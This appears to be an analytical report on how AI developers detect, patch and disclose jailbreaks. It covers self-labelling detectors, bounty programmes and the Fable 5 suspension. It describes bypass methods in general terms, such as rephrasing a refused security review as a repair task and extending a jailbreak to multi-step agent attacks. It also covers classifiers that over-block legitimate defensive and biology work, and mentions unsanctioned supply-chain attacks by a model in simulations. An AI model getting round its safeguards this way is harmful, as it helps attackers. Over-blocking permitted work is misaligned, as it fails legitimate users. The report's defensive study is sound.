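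This works only if the detector starts out accurate. When the researchers gave it one week of correctly labelled data and retrained it monthly, it caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% without retraining. When the labels stayed correct, it caught 99.8%.

The weekly retrained detector did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. It caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two families of machine-written jailbreak that were absent from its training data. Retraining it on its own labels would make this worse, because most of those attacks would be added to the training data as harmless prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found a similar weakness in an existing open filter, which detected 50%, 20% and 12% of attacks from three families it had not been trained on.

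These results fit with those of Peng and colleagues, whose modified attacks were all variants of attacks already shown to the filter. One good example can help a filter a lot in recognizing variants of the same attack, but it helps little with an attack that works in a completely different way.

Piet and colleagues therefore added a second system that detects attacks by their effects. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the reusable part of the prompt from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the new answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the prompt as a jailbreak, so it is in effect an automatic test of universality. It caught 51% of the successful attacks from one unfamiliar family and 79% from the other. It also flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, so the researchers suggest using its flags to alert human analysts instead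 of to retrain the filter automatically.

The study's attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it, and the data come from human-written, single-message jailbreaks from 2023. Attacks may now change faster than weekly self-labelling can follow. Retraining may also help against newer automated attacks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports a preliminary analysis by Anthropic, which suggests that training classifiers on prompts from that attack may help them detect unseen ones.

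### How OpenAI and Anthropic respond

OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme around the clock. When somebody reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests it again. OpenAI also tracks whether it has fixed each problem that outside red-teamers find. Automated red-teaming continues after launch.

Retraining a classifier on new attacks can make it worse at recognising old ones, so regression tests are necessary even if nobody deliberately weakens a safeguard. OpenAI also has to train new activation classifiers for each model. In August, ChatGPT users got new versions of GPT-5.6 while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, kept the July versions, so a fix had to work on both.

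A developer needs to rerun each old jailbreak many times to check whether it still works on a new model version. By the rule of three, an attack must fail about 30 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that it works less than 10% of the time. For 500 old jailbreaks, that is about 15,000 runs per version, which the developer can automate.

Anthropic's equivalent is part of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it introduced in 2025 for models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's report on those safeguards lists rapid response alongside real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty and threat intelligence. The bounty also tests whether the company's monitoring detects attacks, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. This test matters because developers cannot respond to a private jailbreak until they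 detect it.

*Rapid Poison* describes Anthropic's system as using the method of Peng and colleagues. It found that attackers can corrupt the data that such a system learns from, so a developer that retrains quickly still needs to check the new training examples.

Neither company has published a typical or maximum time for fixing a universal jailbreak. "24/7" describes when OpenAI's team works, not how long it takes. The published times all concern something slightly different:

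- OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The flaws let an attacker hijack somebody else's agent, and part of the attack relied on ordinary software weaknesses.
- OpenAI gave SecureBio updated configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, seven days after hearing that an early variant had stopped refusing some biology requests. That was a lapse in refusals before release.
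- Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a 19-day suspension, with a new classifier against the bypass that Amazon had reported. The suspension also involved the government, so it does not show how long the classifier took to build.

These cases suggest that urgent fixes take days or a few weeks. These fixes were probably faster than average, because each case involved a government body, an organised tester or a suspended product. A fix may take longer when an unknown researcher reports the jailbreak.

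The Fable 5 classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the reported technique, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). This is a good result for the original attack, but Anthropic would need to report a separate figure for variants it did not train on to allow a comparison with the 93.6% that Peng and colleagues achieved on modified attacks.

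### Why GPT-5.6 could pass one test and fail another

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 seem to conflict. The company's best automated jailbreak solved 10.0% of CyberGym tasks with the initial safeguards and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. OpenAI also says it mitigated all the findings of its four private red-teaming organisations before launch.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to mitigate the jailbreaks the Institute reported, but the Institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

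Both results can be true because OpenAI reran a fixed attack, while the Institute could devise a new one after each fix. OpenAI had used the automated attack to decide what to strengthen, so the attack's later failure is strong evidence that the fix worked against that attack. If OpenAI ran 1,000 tasks and the jailbreak succeeded on none, its true success rate is probably below 0.3%. But rerunning the same attack, however many times, can't show how the system would handle one that nobody has tried.

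A simple model shows how a developer could fix every reported jailbreak without slowing the next search much. Suppose N jailbreaks remain and testers find each one at a rate of λ per hour. The average time until they find any of them is

T = 1 / (N · λ)

If there are 100 jailbreaks and each would take 500 hours to find by itself, a tester finds the first in five hours on average. Patching ten of them raises that average to about 5.6 hours. The developer would have to patch 90 to raise it to 50 hours.

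Patching works better if a few easily found jailbreaks account for most discoveries. If five of them make up half the total rate of discovery, patching those five doubles the average time it takes to find a jailbreak. It also helps if each patch blocks a whole family of attacks.

The best evidence on which case applies to GPT-5.6 would be how long the Institute took to find a jailbreak in each round. Rising times would mean the fixes were using up the easy weaknesses, while flat times would mean plenty remained. OpenAI says only that testers often needed hours.

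Attackers may also be able to repair a patched jailbreak. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system, built by government testers, that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. A patch that cuts an attack's success rate from 70% to 5% may therefore leave such a system a more useful starting point than a patch that cuts it to zero.

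The Institute's testers succeeded within hours, but they had grey-box access, so an outsider might take longer. When GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI had fixed the universal jailbreaks it knew about, but the testers' success gave it good reason to expect more.

### Did the fixes carry over to Astra?

The safeguard tests for GPT-6 Astra are more informative about patching because they cover old attacks, variations on them and new techniques separately. OpenAI found no material regressions on the historical jailbreaks it tested, which doesn't rule out small ones. Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench.

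This is better evidence than the fall to 0% for GPT-5.6, because a patch that covered only the original wording would probably have failed against some of the variations. But Astra was a new model with much stronger refusals, so its training may explain the result more than the patches OpenAI made for earlier models.

OpenAI's search for new techniques found more jailbreaks. It added mitigations but did not report success rates from before and after them, and it was still testing them against new and adapted attacks when it published the card. As in the research on filters, the safeguards held against known attacks and their variants, but new kinds of attack sometimes worked.

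One measured part of the automated testing used about 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, compared with 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The lower figure counts only the compute Astra itself used, not the attacking models', and OpenAI says its newer attackers find more with the same compute. The two totals therefore don't show which model OpenAI searched more thoroughly.

The four private organisations that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria were stricter than the initial ones for GPT-5.6 because an attack also had to leave the model able to do the work. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the stricter criteria.

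OpenAI's card reports no jailbreak testing of Astra by the UK AI Security Institute, which had broken GPT-5.6 every time, so the most useful comparison between the two models is missing. The Institute's published work on Astra instead covers the model's hacking ability and its unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations. There is therefore no public evidence of whether the Institute's experts would now need days instead of hours to jailbreak the model.

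### What patches cost legitimate users

GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can interfere with harmless work and lets ChatGPT and Codex users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. It does not say how many of the extra blocks affect legitimate users.

The new safeguards could block many legitimate requests. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 100 requests per million and the new ones block 1,000. If only 300 requests per million are misuse, at least 700 of the 1,000 blocked requests must be legitimate, even if the classifier catches all the misuse. If misuse is much more common, most of the extra blocks could be correct. A tenfold rise in blocks therefore doesn't show that detection has improved unless OpenAI also reports how many blocks were correct.

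"Potentially harmful" also includes dual-use work that OpenAI would allow a vetted defender to do. With default safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of defensive tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, and Astra completed 2.4%. On authorised red-teaming tasks, they completed 8% and 7.4%. Astra is much more capable at hacking than Sol, so its low scores must be due to the safeguards. With the access level for vetted defenders, Sol and Astra completed 90% and 92% of the exploit tasks, and 66% and 76.9% of the red-teaming tasks. OpenAI deals with over-refusal of this kind of work mainly by checking who the user is, which does little for legitimate defenders who have not yet been approved, such as a small company's only security engineer.

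Anthropic made a similar choice with Fable 5. Its cyber classifiers have a wider safety margin than those of earlier models, so they block requests that don't look very clearly safe. This can stop variants that nobody has seen yet, but it also blocks more of the ordinary security work that people ask for. Anthropic says it can adjust the margin, which gives it a quick but crude way to respond to a new attack.

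Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier and later narrowed it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company expected many false positives and accepted them so that people in other fields could use the model. The false positives affected biologists, whose blocked questions went to a less capable model.

A fix can also block more legitimate requests while the developer is still adjusting it. When Anthropic changed its restrictions on using Fable 5 to develop other frontier models, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers for new threats. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that the safeguards would create more friction than the company ultimately wanted and might interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

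### How testing reveals a bad patch

A developer can make almost any patch look good by testing it only on the reported attack. The hypothetical results below show how three patches that all stop the original jailbreak can differ on other tests. "Nearby" requests are legitimate requests on the same subject as the jailbreak or in a similar style, and are 1% of all traffic.

| Test | Before | Too narrow | Too broad | Better fix |
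|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack succeeds | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unseen variants succeed | 60% | 55% | 2% | 5% |
| Nearby legitimate requests blocked | 2% | 2% | 35% | 4% |
| All traffic blocked | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.38% | 0.07% |

A narrow patch fails on variants, so testers should keep some variants out of the training data. These held-out variants also need to come from a different source than the training examples. If one model writes both sets, the filter may learn that model's writing patterns and score well without recognising the attack.

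The broad patch stops the most variants, but it also blocks more than a third of nearby legitimate requests. Averaged over all traffic, this raises the refusal rate by only a third of a percentage point. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on a general collection of ChatGPT queries, so their test could have missed such a problem. They had also trained the filter on harmless queries from the same collection, which they say partly explains why refusals rose so little.

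Testing nearby requests directly also requires a much smaller sample. For an 80% chance of detecting the better fix's rise from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 1,100 nearby requests for each version of the safeguards. Detecting the corresponding rise from 0.05% to 0.07% in all traffic takes about 235,000 requests per version.

Testers should also find out which layer is stopping the variants. If the retrained classifier misses them but the model refuses, the product will pass the test, and the weakness may return with the next model. In tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute switch off selected protections to probe the others separately. Testers can use the same approach to check whether a patched classifier blocks the variants on its own.

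A developer that finds a patch too broad will want to narrow it, as Anthropic did in biology. After each change, it has to rerun the original jailbreak and the held-out variants, because letting legitimate requests through again may also let the attack through.

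## How do outside findings reach the developer?

A developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about, and people outside the company find many of them. The route a finding takes to the developer affects what the finder can test, who judges the result and what the public learns.

| Route | Access | Who decides severity and deadlines | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted red team | Often more than users get, before release | The developer | Usually nothing; the developer summarises the work |
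| Government institute | Similar, sometimes with the exact policy wording | The institute forms its own view, but the developer decides on fixes | Its own reports, often without naming the model |
| Closed bounty | A test version or a named product, after vetting | The developer | Very little without permission |
| Open disclosure programme | The ordinary product | The developer grades the finding and agrees on timing with the finder | The finding, after the agreed date |
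| Unsolicited report | The ordinary product | The developer, if it replies | Anything, at the finder's own legal risk |
| Public post | The ordinary product | Nobody, before the post appears | Anything, at the finder's own legal risk |

### Contracted testers see more than attackers do

The four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 got access on 3 June 2026, five weeks before the launch on 9 July. OpenAI gave them a custom API endpoint that behaved like the product but also showed the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' labels in real time. OpenAI says this let the testers probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have.

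OpenAI set the criteria for a universal jailbreak and decided which findings to test further. It fixed everything the outside organisations reported before launch, but its system card does not give their names or the number of jailbreaks they found.

Hiring several organisations helps most if they search differently. Suppose each of the four has a 30% chance of finding a particular weakness. If they search independently, there is a 76% chance that at least one will find it. If they all try the same techniques, the chance stays near 30%. At launch, the UK AI Security Institute still expected further testing to find more jailbreaks, so the four had probably not found everything.

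These findings are hard to convert into the effort a real attacker would need. Suppose a tester who can see the labels finds a jailbreak in five hours. If an attacker without labels takes five times as long, that is 25 hours, which a hobbyist could manage over a few weekends. If the attacker takes 500 times as long, it is 2,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. OpenAI does not estimate this multiple. A developer could measure it by timing two similar teams on the same target, one with labels and one without. A single team could not do both runs because it would remember what had worked.

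The multiple also applies only to finding the jailbreak, because someone who receives a finished one can use it without seeing the labels. The extra access is worthwhile for a developer that wants to fix as many weaknesses as possible before launch, but it makes the hours spent finding a jailbreak a poor measure of safety.

### What the bounties ask for

Bounties bring in people whom a developer would not have thought to hire. OpenAI and Anthropic both run closed bounties for biology, and Anthropic also runs an open one for cyber jailbreaks. HackerOne, which manages bug bounties for other firms, hosts both of Anthropic's programmes.

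| | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One prompt that gets answers to five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation | A jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions | Any potential cyber jailbreak |
| Reward | $25,000, later $50,000 | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | None |
| Who can take part | Invited red-teamers and accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
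| Secrecy | A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers prompts, answers, findings and communications | An NDA covers all jailbreaks, including fixed ones | No NDA |

OpenAI limited its bounty to GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, so a winning prompt might not have worked in ChatGPT. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. On 9 July, OpenAI turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme that also covered GPT-5.6, and planned to drop GPT-5.5 after 27 July.

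Requiring a single prompt also excludes attacks that would be just as useful to a criminal. OpenAI (2025) had offered a fixed $10,000 prize for attacks that used several prompts, but the GPT-5.5 terms dropped it and left only smaller awards at the company's discretion.

Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the classifiers currently in use, so their findings apply to the live product. It scores answers for detail and accuracy on an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale. It sometimes runs extra rounds on unreleased classifiers, as it did while preparing its ASL-3 safeguards.

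The pay is modest for the work involved. Results from the latest Anthropic bounty with published hours imply that people as skilled as its participants would need an average of at least 580 hours to find each jailbreak. At that rate, a $35,000 reward comes to at most $60 an hour, and most participants would earn nothing. The UK AI Security Institute's top salary for staff below its senior leaders is equivalent to about $108 an hour. The bounty is therefore worth entering only for people who expect to be much faster than average, or who would enjoy the work anyway.

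### What happened in the bounties?

OpenAI's July notice about the programme gives no result for GPT-5.5, but testing still had 18 days to run. OpenAI also doubled the reward in that notice, which might mean that nobody had won yet, or only that it wanted more people to attack a more capable model.

Anthropic has published more about its bounties. Sharma and colleagues reported the number of participants, the estimated hours and the best scores from their trial of the prototype classifiers. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bounty had found a universal jailbreak in its first-generation classifiers.

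When a bounty ends without a published result, what readers can infer depends on which results the company usually publishes. If OpenAI always announced bounties that nobody won but only half of those that somebody won, a missing announcement would mean that somebody had won, whereas if it never announced results, readers could infer nothing. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by promising, before a bounty opens, to publish the number of participants, hours and successful entries regardless of the outcome.

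The secrecy terms may also reduce the number of people who take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Hacker News users mostly criticized the GPT-5.5 bounty, and one wrote that the work interested them but the NDA was a lot to ask. These comments are weak evidence of how many skilled testers stayed away, but they raise one serious objection, that participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submission. OpenAI's NDA covers all findings, so a tester who believes the company wrongly dismissed a dangerous jailbreak cannot take the evidence elsewhere.

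### Reporting without an invitation

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most people who find a jailbreak have no good way to report it. When they wrote in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability programmes they had, which covered ordinary security flaws, such as those that give access to other users' accounts.

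Google directs people to two reporting tools in its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both. One lets the user mark a reply as unsafe but sends no acknowledgement. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Neither has a place to describe the jailbreak method, so Google would receive an example of a harmful answer without learning how to produce others.

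Google's reason is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Research on rapid response supports this claim for variants of a known attack, though Google is right that a patch doesn't remove the underlying weakness. But Google would still need to know what to fix, even if every fix took a year.

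SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He later found newer Grok models much more resistant to his jailbreak, so the company may have acted on the report without telling him. A finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or never read the email, and may post the jailbreak publicly to force a response.

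Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, is well known enough to get developers to listen, but the developers still set their own deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's records of known risks could later help somebody prove negligence. The motive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it led any company to ignore a report. Ignoring reports would also be risky, because the finder has a copy of the email and a court might think worse of a company that never answered it.

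### What does secrecy protect?

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings confidential. Anyone can copy a working prompt, so publishing it before a patch lets attackers use a jailbreak they didn't have to find themselves. Details of the classifiers would help people design new attacks. If the test questions leaked, participants could tune their prompts to those questions, and the bounty would no longer test whether a jailbreak is universal.

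A copy of the model set aside for attack testing would be very useful to a criminal, especially if it displays classifier labels. Restricting access to vetted testers makes it less likely that the developer gives a criminal such a copy.

The disagreement is mainly about what happens after a fix. Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may reveal that it exists and that they took part, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic, however, may publish the data they submit and keep it indefinitely.

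In conventional software security, someone who found a flaw usually kept quiet for a few months while the company fixed it, and could then publish. In the meantime, they could still warn others who were affected. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, NDAs have been weakening this practice in ordinary bug bounties too. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

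There is a stronger case for keeping jailbreaks secret for longer than most software flaws, because a prompt that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model, or an attacker may be able to change it so that it works again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave largely accept this. They would let NDAs keep covering full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable deadline. They also want exceptions that let researchers tell governments and other affected developers.

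That seems a sensible compromise. Knowing that a universal jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how many days the fix took would help customers and policymakers a great deal but attackers very little. Keeping those facts secret is much harder to justify than keeping the prompt secret.

Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can accept less secrecy. Anthropic opened the programme after the dispute over Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding, coordinate the date of publication and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about cyber than biology because the suspension of Fable 5 put it under pressure, not because the risks differ.

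Another possible explanation is that developers can often patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, but no comparable patch can protect people from a pathogen once its recipe is published. This difference justifies stricter handling of biological answers and working prompts, but it doesn't justify stopping a participant from saying, a year later, that they found a jailbreak and Anthropic fixed it.

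### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow its rules. It matters because the usual terms of service prohibit attempts to get harmful output, so a tester has to break them to find anything to report. Accepted bounty participants have permission to do this within the programme, but independent researchers may have no such permission.

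Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the safe harbours companies already offer may not protect people who find jailbreaks, because they often apply to standard security programmes, many of which explicitly exclude jailbreaks. Someone who breaks into a test account on a company's website could therefore have clearer protection than someone who jailbreaks its chatbot.

HackerOne records its standard safe harbour separately from its safe harbour for AI research. For Anthropic's old vulnerability disclosure programme, which has since moved to a new bug bounty and no longer takes reports, HackerOne listed the standard safe harbour as in place and left the AI field empty. The empty field doesn't prove that Anthropic refused the AI protection, but a researcher checking the record could not have assumed that the standard safe harbour covered jailbreaks.

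Under a safe harbour, a company can promise not to sue a researcher or close their account, but a prosecutor can still bring a case. The promise also doesn't bind other companies, so a researcher who tests a jailbreak on several developers' models needs a separate promise from each.

### When one jailbreak works on several models

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is the most valuable kind for an attacker and the hardest to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a researcher who submits one under either company's biology NDA may then tell the other affected developers. The researcher's only safe option may be to warn the others before signing. That takes time, and if someone else reports the same jailbreak first, the researcher may lose the payment from Anthropic, which pays only for novel jailbreaks.

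Developers can also pass findings to each other. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it more and to publish how much they use it.

Private bounty companies provide another route. 0DIN buys jailbreaks from researchers and tests new models against its collection. It reported that 11 jailbreaks already in the collection worked on Fable 5 at launch. 0DIN sells its knowledge of jailbreaks, so it benefits from reporting a high number, and the count alone doesn't show how dangerous the answers were. Still, the result suggests that a collection of jailbreaks found in many companies' models can reveal problems that a developer's own regression tests miss.

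Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that all jailbreak reports from outside researchers eventually go to an independent clearinghouse. It would check the submitter's identity, grade the jailbreak, and notify every affected developer at the same time. The developers would have a fixed period to repair their systems before the researcher could publish a general account. Developers would fund the rewards for researchers, and the clearinghouse would publish how often jailbreaks appeared in each model and how long the fixes took.

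The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated repairs to software from different companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to respond.

A fixed deadline matters because one slow company can hold up everyone else. Suppose a jailbreak affects five developers, and each has an 80% chance of fixing it within 30 days. If their speeds are independent, the chance that all five finish in time is only 33%. Waiting for the last company could leave customers of the other four uninformed for months. Publishing the full prompt on day 30 would usually leave at least one model exposed. Publishing a general account of the jailbreak while keeping the prompt secret avoids most of both problems.

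### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

Pliny the Liberator has tried both publishing his findings and withholding them. SecurityWeek covered his June post about Fable 5, and Anthropic quickly replied in public, but he and Anthropic disagreed about whether he had found a serious jailbreak.

In July, Pliny said he had a jailbreak that worked on all the flagship models, but he withheld it. Posting the prompt would have let others check his claim, but it would also have given the jailbreak to people who wanted to use it. A closed bounty could have paid him, but he would have had to be admitted, sign an NDA and meet that company's definition of success. He could have sent any cyber findings on Fable 5 to Anthropic's open programme, which doesn't pay but would have left him free to tell other developers. To reach Google, SpaceXAI or Meta, he would have had to use general reporting tools or personal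 contacts.

Pliny's claim that the jailbreak worked on every flagship model remains unverified, because no developer appears to have publicly confirmed receiving, reproducing or fixing it. He may have reported the jailbreak privately, in which case an NDA could prevent him from saying so.

Withholding a prompt stops attackers from copying it but not from discovering it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Pliny, for example, had earlier developed similar jailbreaks independently. If there were a 10% chance each month that an attacker would find the withheld jailbreak, the chance of one finding it within six months would be 47%, unless the developers fixed it first.

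## When does a jailbreak stop or delay a model's release?

Developers usually release a model even when testers expect to find more jailbreaks in it. The clearest exceptions of 2026 both involve Anthropic. In June, it withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after launch because of a US government order over a reported jailbreak. In November, it disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not good enough.

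### The Fable 5 withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with its cyber safeguards lifted, for a small group of vetted defenders. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. An outside bounty had produced none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic released the model anyway, arguing that any remaining jailbreaks would be slow and costly enough for it to catch them before anyone used them at scale.

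The Institute built this jailbreak within hours and then extended it to agent tasks. After two more days of work, it sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several malicious steps with tools, Xander Davies wrote that day in a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

Amazon's researchers found a different bypass. The timeline draws mainly on Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's statements. Times are US Eastern.

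| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, night | Amazon tells US officials about its bypass |
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control order reaches Anthropic |
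| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new classifier |

The Commerce Department's order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. According to the Center for a New American Security, the US had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

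An export control was an odd tool for this problem. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, whom the order did not cover. The order also removed Mythos 5, even though its users already had the cyber abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block.

### How serious was it?

Amazon's bypass got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and write exploit code for one of them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and says Anthropic did not pay her. In her account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to the closely related task of repairing it, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn the results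 into test scripts. Moussouris told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, took the opposite view. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he described a bypass of the guardrails that separate a consumer product from Mythos's full cyber abilities. He argued that a bypass can hardly be minor if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

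Anthropic called the bypass narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, and said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. About 100 security experts later signed an open letter arguing that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*.

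Sacks judged the bypass by what the guardrails protected, while Anthropic judged it by what the model produced. The evidence supports Anthropic's view of the output, since weaker models could do the same work.

But Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, and doesn't show whether the same technique could have got Fable 5 to reveal flaws that only it can find. The UK Institute had just taken two days to extend a jailbreak from single answers to multi-step attacks, so officials had some reason to doubt that a narrow bypass would remain limited. The exploit code also makes it harder to describe the work as routine defence, since Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit development.

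Anthropic also said in its statement that nobody had disclosed to it even a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That is hard to reconcile with the malicious answers and tool use that the Institute obtained. Anthropic may have meant that the Institute's results gave attackers nothing specific to Mythos, which is what it said about the findings it had received. Even so, the Institute's jailbreak looks at least as worrying as Amazon's, and Anthropic knew about the Institute's work before launch. Only Amazon's finding led to a withdrawal, so severity alone can't explain that decision.

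### Where the process broke down

Two outside teams had found ways past a new model's safeguards by the end of its launch week.

Amazon took its finding to senior officials, and at least five other companies called the administration on Thursday evening and Friday morning. SiliconANGLE, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary, whose department does not test AI models. It is unclear whether Amazon had told Anthropic first. Anthropic did not yet have a public programme for cyber jailbreaks, but Amazon is a major investor in the company and could have contacted it directly.

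Careful comparison with other models came after the decision. The order arrived less than a day after Amazon's call. By then Anthropic had looked at a demonstration and checked that other models could do similar work, but it did not publish its model-by-model results until 30 June. Such a comparison could have settled much of the factual dispute before the shutdown. It would still have left open what to do, because there was no agreed severity scale and each side could define "narrow" and "serious" as it liked.

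The two sides also disagree about what they told each other. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he declined. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got no details of the threat on the 1 p.m. call, and Anthropic says it had only "verbal evidence" from the government. Both accounts could be true, since a company might well refuse to pull a product from hundreds of millions of people without seeing the case in writing, and officials might take that refusal as arrogance. One person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness".

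The government and Anthropic may not have been discussing the same risk. Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared, so it was hard for outsiders to check its reasons.

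The new classifier blocks nearly every use of Amazon's technique, but Anthropic says it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic lists fixing simple or already known flaws as a benign use, so the patch probably hampers some of the defensive work that the order's critics wanted to protect.

Anthropic says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that its order had treated as inadequate.

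The patch may not have been enough to end the suspension. Willison noted in mid-June that a source familiar with the administration's thinking had suggested the solution might be an "attitude fix". When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

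Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. On 10 June, two days before the order, Axios reported Amodei's call for mandatory testing (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In its statement on the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### What CNAS proposed

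CNAS published its proposals on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It argued that jailbreaks will keep turning up, so the government needs a routine way to judge them:

1. **Monitoring.** CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage.
2. **Central intake.** The two agencies would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models, share the results across government and decide what to make public.
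3. **Severity.** They would rate each jailbreak on CNAS's four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.
4. **Response.** The government would choose a measure to fit the rating. The options run from a patch, through broader repairs and identity checks, to cutting off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their own systems.

Amazon's bypass would probably have received a low rating under this scheme. It gave access to only a narrow kind of work, needed manual steps and produced little that other models could not. It would score high only on how easily others could reproduce it. A low rating would suggest patching the bypass while keeping the model on sale. The Institute's jailbreak would rate higher because it kept working through several steps of an attack.

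The plan is weakest at linking ratings to responses. CNAS lists the possible measures but doesn't say what rating justifies each one. In June, officials and Anthropic could have agreed on every score and still disagreed about whether to withdraw the model.

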